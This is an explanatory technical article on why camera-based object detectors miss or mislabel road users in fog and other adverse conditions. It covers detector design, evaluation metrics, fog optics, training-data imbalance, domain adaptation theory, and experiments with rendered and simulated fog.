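# Failures of vision models in fog and other adverse conditions, and their consequences for the safety of automated driving

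## How a camera detector works and what fog does to its image

Many cars now carry cameras, and an onboard computer uses an object detector to find other road users in the images. An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car's braking and steering functions act on these detections. Developers train detectors mostly on images taken in clear weather. In fog, glare, heavy rain or darkness, a detector may miss a pedestrian or misclassify a cyclist, and its output may not show that anything is wrong.

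How much a missed detection matters depends on whether a human is supervising. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or keeps its distance under constant human supervision. An automated driving system drives without supervision, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer designed it for, such as road types, speeds, times of day and weather. With driver assistance, the human may still see a pedestrian the camera system missed, although fog impairs human vision too. An automated vehicle has no human supervisor to catch the error, so its developer must either make its perception good enough for fog or exclude fog from the ODD. If fog is excluded, the vehicle needs a way to detect it.

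### From pixels to a list of objects

A camera frame enters the detector as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layers of the network slide small tables of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. After training, some filters give a large output where a dark region meets a bright one, and others where a certain colour or texture occurs. Later layers run filters over the outputs of earlier ones, so their outputs depend on larger patterns, such as a wheel or a pair of legs. Engineers call all these outputs features.

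The network must then turn features into boxes. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a design that is old but easy to follow. Its features form a coarse grid of about 2,400 positions. At each position the network starts from nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes more than 21,000 candidates per image. For each candidate it computes four numbers that shift and stretch the reference box to fit, and a score for whether the box holds any object. In the paper's larger network, each position draws on a patch of the image 228 pixels across, so the score also depends on an object's surroundings. About 300 of the best candidates go on to a second stage, which picks a class for each and adjusts the box again.

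Newer "one-stage" detectors drop the proposal step and predict classes and boxes together, in one pass over the grid. Another family uses transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part, to produce a fixed-size set of predictions directly. Detectors have become much faster over the decade. Ren and colleagues reached 5 frames a second, or 200 milliseconds per image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own account of a current one-stage family, reports 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, depending on model size.

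Most detectors based on filters also put several overlapping boxes on the same car. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. YOLO26 can skip this step because its training includes a branch that learns to give one box per object.

Small objects are hard to detect even in good weather. Jocher and colleagues explain that in earlier detectors of this kind, an object smaller than one cell of the feature grid could go through training without affecting what the network learned. YOLO26 is designed to fix this. Distant road users appear small in the image. With a 100-degree camera and images 1,280 pixels wide, a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian 50 metres away is about 18 pixels high and 5 wide.

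The software next discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, sets this at 0.25 by default. A higher threshold removes more false boxes, but also more of the boxes around real objects that are faint, small or half-hidden. If a carmaker sets the threshold too high, the car can drive on towards a person whose box was discarded, and if it sets the threshold too low, the car can brake for shadows.

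A tracker then links boxes from one frame to the next and estimates each object's direction and speed. Many trackers need several matching boxes before they start tracking a new object, and they carry a known object forward for a few frames if its box disappears. One missed frame therefore does little harm, but a pedestrian who gets no box in frame after frame is never tracked.

The planner comes last and chooses the car's path from the tracked objects. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) describes this modular chain as typical and points out that missing an object on a collision course also compromises the planner's output. Some developers now train a single network to go from pixels to a path, with no list of boxes in between, but its input is the same foggy image.

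### Counting misses and false alarms

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They usually measure how well two boxes agree by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000, so their intersection over union is 0.6. This prediction counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5. With a shift of 20 pixels, the value falls to 0.33 and the prediction fails. Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead match objects by the distance between their centres, a convention common in three-dimensional detection.

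A miss is a real object for which the detector keeps no box after applying the threshold. A false alarm is a kept box that matches no real object. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so the miss rate is one minus recall.

Suppose a frame contains four pedestrians and one cyclist, and the detector returns six boxes labeled "pedestrian". The table lists the boxes by score, with the precision and recall that would result from setting the threshold just below each score.

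| Score | What is in the box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | pedestrian A | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.81 | pedestrian B | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.55 | the cyclist | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.30 | pedestrian C | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.12 | a signpost | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.08 | pedestrian D | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

At a threshold of 0.25, the car has boxes for A, B, C and the cyclist but misses D. At 0.5, it also misses C. At 0.05, it misses nobody but mistakes a signpost for a person. The cyclist's box is wrongly labelled as a pedestrian. Because researchers score each class separately, this box counts as a false alarm for pedestrians and, if no other box covers the cyclist, as a miss for cyclists, even though a car would probably brake for either label.

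Average precision condenses such a table into one number. It adds up the precision at each row, weighted by how much recall rose there: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67, or about 0.85. The mean over all classes is mean average precision (mAP), the score that most studies of detectors report. Many studies also average over ten overlap criteria, from 0.50 to 0.95, which lowers the score considerably. By this measure, the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A score of 57.5 does not mean that a model finds 57.5% of objects.

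A detector's mAP does not give its miss rate in a car, because mAP sums over many confidence thresholds and a car uses only one. In the example, the box for pedestrian D, with a score of 0.08, adds to average precision even though a car with a threshold of 0.25 would discard it. Standard tools count such boxes too, and Ultralytics' software includes scores as low as 0.001 when it computes mAP. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) constructs detection results with the same average precision but quite different faults. In one, the detector finds every object but half its boxes are false alarms. In another, it raises no false alarms but misses half the objects.

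Average precision also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If fog cut every score in the table to a quarter of its value, the order would stay the same, and so would the average precision of 0.85. But the highest score would now be 0.23, below the threshold of 0.25, so the car would have no boxes left. This is an extreme case, since real fog does not reduce all scores by the same factor, but it shows that average precision can stay high while the car loses detections.

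mAP also gives every object of a class the same weight. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's example, missing a vehicle heading straight for the car could kill someone, but missing one that is driving away faster than the car changes nothing. They weighted objects by distance, by how close their path would come to the car and by how soon they would reach that closest point, then re-scored nine detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In several settings, the detector at the top of the usual ranking was no longer the best choice. A safety engineer would want recall at the threshold the car uses, broken down by class, distance and visibility, but studies of bad weather seldom report it that way.

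### The fog equation

Fog is a suspension of water droplets, and the droplets scatter light. Light from a pedestrian's coat sets out towards the camera and some of it gets deflected on the way. At the same time, droplets along the line of sight deflect daylight into the lens, and this added light is known as airlight. A foggy pixel is the sum of the two, as *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) sets out in its survey of the optics. The standard equation is:

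I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

Here x is a position in the image, I is the brightness the camera records there, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, roughly the brightness of the fog at the horizon. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The attenuation coefficient β, measured per metre, is higher in thicker fog. In clear air β is close to zero, so t is close to 1 and I is close to J. For a distant object in thick fog, t approaches zero and the pixel's brightness approaches A, regardless of what the object is.

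An object and the background right beside it, at the same distance, receive the same airlight, A (1 − t). The airlight cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other, leaving the clear-air difference multiplied by t. Because t falls exponentially with distance, contrast does too.

Visibility is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5% of its clear-air value. *Into the Fog* (2024), a study of object tracking in fog, notes that 5% represents the limit of the human eye. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln 20/β, or about 3/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) uses the same relation and the meteorological definition of fog, a visibility under 1 kilometre, which puts β at 0.003 per metre or more. Some meteorological texts use 2% instead of 5%, which gives V = 3.9/β, a visibility 30% longer for the same air.

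Dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres has a β of 0.06. It is the thickest of the three grades of fog in the simulated driving dataset from *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026). The table shows how this fog changes the brightness of a pedestrian's dark coat, on a scale from 0 to 255. In clear air the coat has a brightness of 40 and the background 80. The fog has a brightness of 200.

| Distance | Contrast left | Coat | Background | Difference |
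|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 100% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 m | 55% | 112 | 134 | 22 |
| 25 m | 22% | 164 | 173 | 9 |
| 50 m | 5% | 192 | 194 | 2 |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 199.6 | 199.7 | 0.1 |

At 100 metres the difference is a tenth of one brightness step. An ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole steps, so the pedestrian is effectively absent from the data, and a better network cannot recover it. The harder cases for a detector are between 25 and 50 metres, where some signal remains. A car covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h and in 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h.

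Many filters in the first layers measure differences between neighbouring pixels, so their outputs shrink along with the contrast. In this fog, a filter whose weights sum to zero gives 22% of its clear-air output over an edge 25 metres away. Colours also shift towards the grey of the fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) say that fog harms deep-learning models through these losses of contrast, edges and colour. The losses are greatest for distant objects, which already cover the fewest pixels.

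The equation leaves out noise, which makes matters worse. In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) enhanced the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was thicker. They write that most of the noise in foggy images is shot noise, the random variation in how many photons reach each pixel. A pixel that registers 10,000 photons will typically vary by about 100, or 1%, which is about the difference between the coat and its background at 50 metres in the table. Averaging over neighbouring pixels would recover some of the signal but blur the fine outline. Stretching the contrast back to its clear-air level does not help by itself, because at that distance it multiplies both the signal and the noise by 20.

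The equation also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, and Sakaridis and colleagues caution that a single value of A is generally valid only by day. At night the light comes from street lamps and headlights, each with its own glow, and Xie and colleagues say the equation cannot describe this case properly. It also omits the light that the scene itself sends into the fog. These limits matter for research because most rendered fog, which researchers add to clear images by computer, comes from this equation. Visibility also has limits as a guide, because it describes how far human eyes can see through the air. A given detector may fail well short of that distance or keep working beyond it, and only testing can show which.

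### Glare, rain, snow and darkness

Other conditions damage an image in ways that do not follow the fog equation. A low sun or an oncoming headlight can drive pixels to their maximum value, erasing the detail there, and light reflected inside the lens spreads a pale veil over the rest of the frame that, unlike fog, does not thicken with distance. Rain in the air acts a little like thin fog, but drops on the lens or windscreen often do more harm because each one bends and blurs the part of the scene behind it, near or far. Wet roads add mirror images of lights and vehicles. Falling snow hides small patches of the scene at random, while snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs and changes how a street looks even in clear air. In darkness the camera collects too little light. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. These conditions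 can also combine, and fog lit by the car's own headlights at night is among the worst cases for a camera.

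## Why training on mostly clear weather leads to errors in fog

In dense fog, a detector trained in clear weather may fail to draw a box around a pedestrian 25 to 50 metres away, even though the camera image still holds a faint trace of the person. This is largely because of how the detector was trained. The training software runs the network on an image, compares its boxes with hand-drawn ones and computes a loss, a number that grows with every missing, misplaced or wrongly labelled box. It then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times. The software minimises the average loss, so each kind of weather counts in proportion to its share of the images.

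### How little a rare condition counts

Suppose 0.2% of the training images are foggy, with as many road users per image as the rest, and the detector misses every road user in them. A change that halves the miss rate in fog, from 100% to 50%, lowers the average miss rate by 0.002 × 50, or 0.1 percentage points. If the same change adds 0.2 points to the miss rate in clear weather, the average rises and training moves away from the change, even though it would have let the detector find half the road users in fog.

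A driving dataset in which 0.2% of images show fog is realistic. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 100,000 video clips that drivers in the United States uploaded, with one labelled frame from each. Its supplement, *BDD100K* (2020), lists 53,525 clear images, 7,888 snowy, 7,125 rainy and 181 foggy. The foggy images are 0.2% of the 88,376 that carry one of the six weather tags. If they are spread evenly, the 70% of the collection meant for training contains about 127 of them. Mohamed and Huang point out that foggy recordings also tend to show fewer vehicles and pedestrians per frame, so the network learns less from each one.

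The shortage of foggy images also affects testing. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) took its rainy, snowy and night-time test images from BDD100K, but for fog it used Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in clear weather, with synthetic fog added.

The averaging argument applies only if the network must lose some accuracy in clear weather to do better in fog. A large network may have enough capacity for both, and may fit all 127 foggy images perfectly. In that case, it still does badly on new foggy images because 127 images cannot cover the ways fog's effects vary with density, distance, light and type of road user.

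An experiment on darkness by Yu and colleagues shows how large the trade-off can be. They trained Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector described earlier, on 30,000 daytime images and, separately, on 30,000 images drawn at random from all hours. Mixed training lowered mAP by 1.1 points by day (29.5 against 30.6) and raised it by 2.4 points at night, dawn and dusk (26.0 against 23.6). On the whole validation set the two detectors differed by only 0.2 points (28.3 against 28.1), although the supplement gives 28.7 for the mixed one. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily overlook the difference in the dark, even though almost half of BDD100K's images are from night, dawn or dusk. Fog makes up only 0.2% of the images, so a difference in fog would barely change the overall score.

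### Distribution shift

Each image x has a correct list y of boxes and classes. The training images and their lists come from a distribution P_train(x, y), and those the car's camera captures in use come from P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y). The usual guarantee of machine learning, that a low error on enough training examples implies a low error on new ones, holds only when the two distributions are equal.

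The joint distribution of images x and correct answers y factors into P(x) P(y | x), and fog can change both factors. P(x), how often each kind of image occurs, changes because grey, low-contrast images become common. If only P(x) changed, the correct answer for any given image would stay the same, and a detector that was right about every possible image would remain right.

The probability of each answer given the image, P(y | x), also changes in fog. A faint vertical smudge above the road is probably a stain on the windscreen or a mark on a distant wall in clear air, but in fog the same pixels may well be a person. A patch of even grey is almost certainly empty in clear air, but it can hide a car in dense fog. For images like these, the answer that was right in training is wrong more often in fog, even if the network learned it perfectly.

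### The adaptation bound and its limits

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can be said about a classifier's error on a "target" distribution when most labelled examples come from a different "source". Here the source S is clear weather and the target T is fog. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can produce, let h be one of them, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates in clear weather and in fog. Their best-known result is an upper limit on the error in fog:

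ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

The term d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree with each other in clear weather and how often they disagree in fog. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses this definition. Some papers, such as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), put a factor of ½ in front of d, which is correct if d is defined as twice this gap.

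The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of clear-weather error and fog error that any single classifier in H can reach. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David as saying that if λ is large, "there is no classifier that performs well on both the source and target domains".

If h is wrong about a foggy image, then either h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. The error of h in fog is therefore at most the error of h* in fog plus their rate of disagreement in fog. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in clear weather by at most d. In clear weather, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

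If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time in clear weather, d is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, its error in fog is at most 35%. For a modern network, d is likely to be much larger. Fog is easy to recognise because it turns the whole image grey, so H will contain a pair of networks that agree on every clear image and give opposite answers on every foggy one. That pair makes d equal to 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on the error. The same would be true of a thin haze that did not harm the car's detector, because d depends on the pair in H whose rate of disagreement changes most between clear weather and fog.

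The terms are also hard to estimate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that unlabelled images from both kinds of weather are enough to estimate a divergence of this type if H has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For large networks, the VC dimension is so high that collecting enough images is infeasible. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* adds that finding the worst pair may be difficult in practice.

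λ poses a more basic problem, because estimating it takes labelled images from fog. An engineer who had enough of those could measure the detector's error in fog directly and would not need the bound. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* also argues that the bound is practical only if each image has one determined label, and in dense fog the same grey patch can occur with a pedestrian behind it or without. The theorem also deals with classification, whereas a detector must find an unknown number of objects and place a box on each.

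The bound does suggest a direction for research, and many adaptation methods try to shrink d by training the network to compute similar features in clear and foggy weather. But *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* derives a lower limit on the joint error of every such method, so similar features alone do not ensure that the detector works in fog.

### How fog upsets a trained network

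One cause of these errors is the visual cues the detector relies on. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", but standard networks mostly answered "elephant", a tendency the researchers called texture bias. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work as showing that texture bias limits how well a network copes with distribution shift, and that training that favours shape helps.

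Texture is a poor cue in fog. Fog reduces all contrasts at a given distance by the same factor, but the brightness differences within a woollen coat are small to begin with, so they are lost in noise and pixel rounding sooner than the coat's outline against a bright street. A network that relies on the coat's texture therefore loses its cue at a shorter distance than one that relies on the outline. Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on everyday objects, so applying their results to driving detectors in fog is an inference, though a plausible one.

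Texture bias is an example of what Geirhos and colleagues later named shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change. A network can also use the background as a shortcut. If nearly all cyclists in the training images ride beside a kerb with parked cars behind them, the kerb and the cars can add to the score for "cyclist". Training tends to preserve this rule because it lowers the average loss. In fog, the parked cars fade along with everything else, so they add less to the score.

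Normalisation can discard a signal that the camera recorded. Many filter-based detectors use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each filter's output and divides the result by a standard deviation. When the detector is in use, both numbers are usually fixed at values from training. For example, a filter might have an average output of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in clear weather, and the edge of a coat might give an output of 20. Normalisation turns this into 2, then the network adds a learned offset, say −0.5, and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 1.5. At 25 metres in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, 22% of the contrast remains, so the same edge gives 4.4. Normalisation turns this into 0.44, and the offset lowers it to −0.06, which the network sets to zero.

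If the software recomputed the standard deviation in the fog and got 2.2, the result would be 1.5 again. But a single standard deviation per filter cannot be right for the whole image, because a car 10 metres away keeps far more contrast than one 50 metres away. Transformers mostly use a different kind of normalisation that computes its statistics from each image, so this mismatch affects them less.

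The last step is the confidence score. A detector typically adds up the evidence for a class into a number z and converts it into a score of 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Since most places in most images contain no object, training pushes z well below zero where there is no evidence. Suppose z is −3 plus 5 times the strength of the evidence:

| Strength of evidence | z | Score | Kept at a threshold of 0.25? |
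|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 40% | −1 | 0.27 | yes |
| 30% | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
| 0% | −3 | 0.05 | no |

As fog reduces contrast, the detector's output moves towards the value it gives for an empty road. The detector has no separate output for "too little contrast to tell", so the planner receives the same output whether fog is hiding a pedestrian or no pedestrian is there.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pedestrians drop out in this way. Mahin and colleagues trained detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog without adaptation (a source-only test). With YOLO11m, an older relative of YOLO26, recall for people was 55% in clear weather and 45% in fog, while precision fell only from 75% to 72%. Falling scores would produce this pattern. But the clear and foggy images came from different datasets, and recall can also drop because an object leaves no usable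 trace in the image. Scores also don't always fall, since some detectors still give high scores to incorrect boxes.

### One loss of contrast, two kinds of error

The same fog can make a detector miss one road user and mislabel another. For example, suppose two cyclists are 25 metres away in fog that leaves 22% of the contrast. A simplified detector has filters that respond only to brightness differences above 10. It labels an upright figure as a cyclist if it detects wheels, and as a pedestrian otherwise.

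The first cyclist's black coat differs from the background by 80 brightness steps in clear air, and the bicycle differs by 20. Both exceed the 10 steps needed for detection, so the detector outputs the label "cyclist". In fog the differences shrink to 18 and 4, so the detector picks up only the coat and labels the cyclist a pedestrian. The second cyclist has the same bicycle but a grey coat, which also differs from the background by 20 in clear air. In fog both differences shrink to 4, and the detector misses the cyclist entirely.

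Real networks give graded responses and combine thousands of features, so their errors are less clear-cut. A wrong label is usually less harmful than a missed detection, but a car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian may predict walking speed for someone moving four times as fast.

### What fog destroys and what the network never learned

No detector could avoid some errors in fog, because the image no longer contains the evidence, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian at 100 metres in dense fog. Other errors occur even though the image contains the evidence, as when normalisation cuts off the coat's edge at 25 metres. Better training can address only this second kind of error. To detect the pedestrian at 100 metres, the car needs another sensor, a camera that records finer differences, or a lower speed. Combining several frames may also recover a signal that no single frame shows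 clearly.

To estimate how much of a detector's error in fog comes from its training and how much from lost information, researchers can train one copy on clear images and another on foggy ones, then test both in the same fog. Anything the fog-trained copy detects must have left some evidence in the image, so its improvement over the clear-trained copy estimates how much of the error was a failure of learning. The remaining gap between the fog-trained copy's performance in fog and the clear-trained copy's performance in clear air is a rough estimate of how much information the fog destroyed.

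Mohamed and Huang made such a comparison using 270,000 clear daytime training images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public driving collection. They rendered fog into the images, once with a visibility of 150 metres throughout and once with five visibility levels from 50 to 300 metres. They then trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOX-S, a one-stage detector, on each version and tested them on separate scenes, both in clear air and with the same kinds of rendered fog. The table shows mAP out of 100, and the last column is calculated from the other scores.

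| Detector | Visibility | Clear-trained, clear air | Clear-trained, fog | Fog-trained, fog | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 150 m | 33.5 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50–300 m | 33.5 | 24.9 | 31.2 | 73% |
| YOLOX-S | 150 m | 26.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 84% |
| YOLOX-S | 50–300 m | 26.8 | 22.1 | 25.5 | 74% |

On this evidence, about three quarters or more of the performance loss in moderate rendered fog happened because the model had failed to learn to handle it. The share is lower for the mixed fog, which is consistent with the physics because the thickest fog in the mix erases more of the image.

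These percentages may not hold on real roads. When Mohamed and Huang tested the same Faster R-CNN models on 1,140 photographs of real fog, the advantage of fog training disappeared. The clear-trained models scored 6.5, those trained on 150-metre fog 6.3, and those trained on mixed fog 5.9. Mohamed and Huang suggest that rendered fog has different features from real fog, and that errors in the estimated depth leave artefacts in the rendered images. A network can learn to rely on these artefacts, which raises its score only in rendered fog. All three scores are very low, probably because the photographs come from a different region and camera, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of fog alone.

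Rendering fog onto a clear photograph also removes less information than real fog does. It dims the photograph's noise along with the signal, whereas a camera in real fog adds new noise to an already faint signal. A fog-trained detector can therefore recover edges from a rendered image that would be lost in a real one.

The labels also distort the results. Mohamed and Huang kept the boxes from the clear images, so their test counts a miss for every road user that the rendered fog hides completely. Someone who labels a real foggy photograph by eye cannot draw a box around an invisible car, so the test leaves that car out. Lost information therefore lowers scores in rendered fog but has little effect on scores in real photographs. Finally, a better-designed or better-trained detector might recover more than this fog-trained one, so the remaining gap can include failures of learning as well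 as lost information.

### Whether more data would be enough

In Mohamed and Huang's experiments, training on more clear-weather images improved the detector in both fog and clear air but did not narrow the gap between them. They repeated the training with 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the images. With ten times as many clear images, the clear-trained Faster R-CNN's score rose from 21.3 to 26.4 in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and from 26.9 to 33.5 in clear air. Its score in fog was 79% of its score in clear air at both training sizes.

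Training on foggy images helped far more than adding clear ones. In the mixed fog, Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 after training on 27,000 images with mixed fog, slightly better than the 24.9 it reached with 270,000 clear images. YOLOX-S needed a quarter of the images to do the same. All the fog was rendered, and the images come from only 270 driving scenes, about a thousand from each, so a tenfold increase in images adds less than a tenfold increase in variety.

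There is stronger evidence that more training data helps when the collection is very large and varied. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested more than 100 detectors on 6,782 images that differ from ordinary photographs, including 961 of rain, snow, fog and similar weather. They fitted a line to the scores of 11 older detectors and found that each extra point of mAP on the standard COCO photographs went with only about 0.45 points on the unusual images. Most older detectors fell close to that line, but models pretrained on very large collections of captioned images scored well above it.

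That supports the value of broad data, but those models also differ from the older ones in design, and captioned web images are likely to include many kinds of weather. Mao and colleagues changed the quantity and variety of the data together. Their weather category mixes several conditions, so it gives no result for fog alone.

If fog were as rare as in BDD100K, a carmaker collecting images at random would need about 50 million to get 100,000 foggy ones. Searching a fleet's recordings for fog is cheaper, but that means changing the mix of conditions rather than relying on quantity. The images still need labels, and if annotators leave out road users they can barely see, training will treat a correct box on a faint pedestrian as a false alarm and lower its score.

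## Experiments with controlled fog: rendered images and fog chambers

Foggy recordings usually also differ from clear ones in lighting and traffic, and are often made on different roads, so when a detector scores lower on them, fog may be only one of the causes. To isolate its effect, researchers need the same scene with and without fog, at densities they choose. They can render fog into clear images, or fill a closed hall with water droplets and photograph fixed objects as the fog thins.

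### Adding fog to clear photographs

Sakaridis and colleagues made Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used set of rendered images, by applying the fog equation to every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street photographs. The equation requires the brightness of the fog, which they estimated from the photograph itself, and the distance to whatever the pixel shows, which took most of the work to get right.

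The Cityscapes cameras took a left and a right image of each scene, and software can estimate the distance to a point from how far it shifts between the two. These estimates contain gaps and large errors. Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded every distance for which the points that were supposed to match had clearly different colours. They then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treated each patch as a flat surface. They fitted a plane through the valid distances in a patch if there were enough of them, and otherwise used the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission values with a filter that kept edges in line with those of the photograph, so that the fog behind a car would not spill over the car's outline.

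Any remaining error in distance changes how foggy an object looks. If a pedestrian stands 40 metres away in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, but the software estimates the distance as 60 metres, the equation leaves 30% of the pedestrian's contrast instead of 45%. This makes the test harder than the stated visibility implies.

Sakaridis and colleagues rendered fog at five densities, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. The hand-drawn labels of the clear images stay valid for the foggy versions. However, most Cityscapes scenes are sunny, and hard shadows look wrong in rendered fog. The result is also wrong if the software takes the fog's brightness from something other than the sky. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only overcast scenes in which the software had picked a sky pixel, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images.

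### The 2019 robustness benchmark

Claudio Michaelis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, an early attempt to measure how well detectors work on damaged images in general. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and a simple fog effect, to the test images of three datasets, each at five strengths. Detectors may not be trained on any of the 15. A detector's score is its average precision over all 75 combinations of damage and strength. The researchers also divide this score by the detector's score on clean images.

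On damaged images, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, 50% on COCO, and 33% on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. Its Cityscapes score fell from 36.4 to 12.2, but the lower figure is an average over all 15 kinds of damage, so it doesn't measure the effect of fog alone. On COCO, nine detectors with clean scores between 35.6 and 50.6 each lost 17.6 to 20.5 points. The better detectors still scored higher on damaged images, but they did not lose noticeably fewer points.

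The result for fog comes from a separate test on Foggy Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN on the clear photographs alone. They trained another on the same photographs plus a "stylised" copy of each, in which software had replaced the surface textures with those of a randomly chosen painting. Neither training set contained foggy images.

| Visibility | mAP, clear photographs only | mAP, with stylised copies |
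|---|---|---|
| clear air | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 600 m | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 300 m | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 |

The ordinary detector lost almost half its score at a visibility of 150 metres. Training on the stylised copies as well cut the loss from 17.7 points to 10.1, with almost no loss in clear air. Because a random texture gives no clue to what an object is, the second detector had to rely more on shape. Its advantage in fog supports the idea that texture bias causes some of the errors, and extends the evidence from a classifier and everyday objects to a detector and street scenes. However, the copies also add variety to the training set, which may account for part of the gain.

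The foggy test probably used all 500 scenes in the Cityscapes validation set, because the ordinary detector's clear-air score here, 36.4, is the same as its score on the full set. Only 52 of those scenes had passed the two checks for realistic fog, so most of the test images were probably ones that Sakaridis and colleagues had left out of their high-quality set.

### FogDrive and graded fog in a simulator

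A driving simulator can output the exact distance to every surface, so researchers don't have to estimate it. Panwar and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator, to produce the FogDrive dataset. It has 666 scenes of 20 seconds each from six simulated towns, with half of the scenes by day and half by night. Each of the 132,996 frames has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The team added fog to the camera images with software described in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019), a project that had rendered fog into 25,000 computer-generated street scenes.

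In a source-only test, Panwar and colleagues trained YOLOv8-m, a one-stage detector pretrained on COCO, further on clear simulated images and tested it on 7,188 frames at each fog density. The table gives the scores out of 100, at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5. The last three columns are average precision for each class.

| Visibility | mAP | Precision | Recall | Cars | Trucks and buses | Vans and large SUVs |
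|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 69.2 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 83.9 | 49.8 | 74.0 |
| 165 m | 56.1 | 81.8 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 33.2 | 57.2 |
| 100 m | 45.9 | 77.5 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| 50 m | 27.2 | 68.9 | 25.3 | 44.0 | 9.2 | 28.4 |

Fog mainly made the model miss vehicles. In the densest fog, recall fell to 25%, so about three of every four labelled vehicles had no correct box, while precision fell only from 81% to 69%. We would expect this pattern if fog pushes the model's scores towards those for an empty road. A car might do worse than the results in the table, because it would normally keep one confidence threshold in all weather. Ultralytics' test software instead reports precision and recall at the threshold that best balances the two on each test set.

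Fog reduced detection accuracy most for trucks, whose average precision fell by a third in the lightest fog, compared with 7% for cars. Trucks and buses make up only 15% of the labelled vehicles, so the detector had fewer examples to learn from. In fog, it may also have labelled some of them as vans, which would count as a miss in one class and a false alarm in the other.

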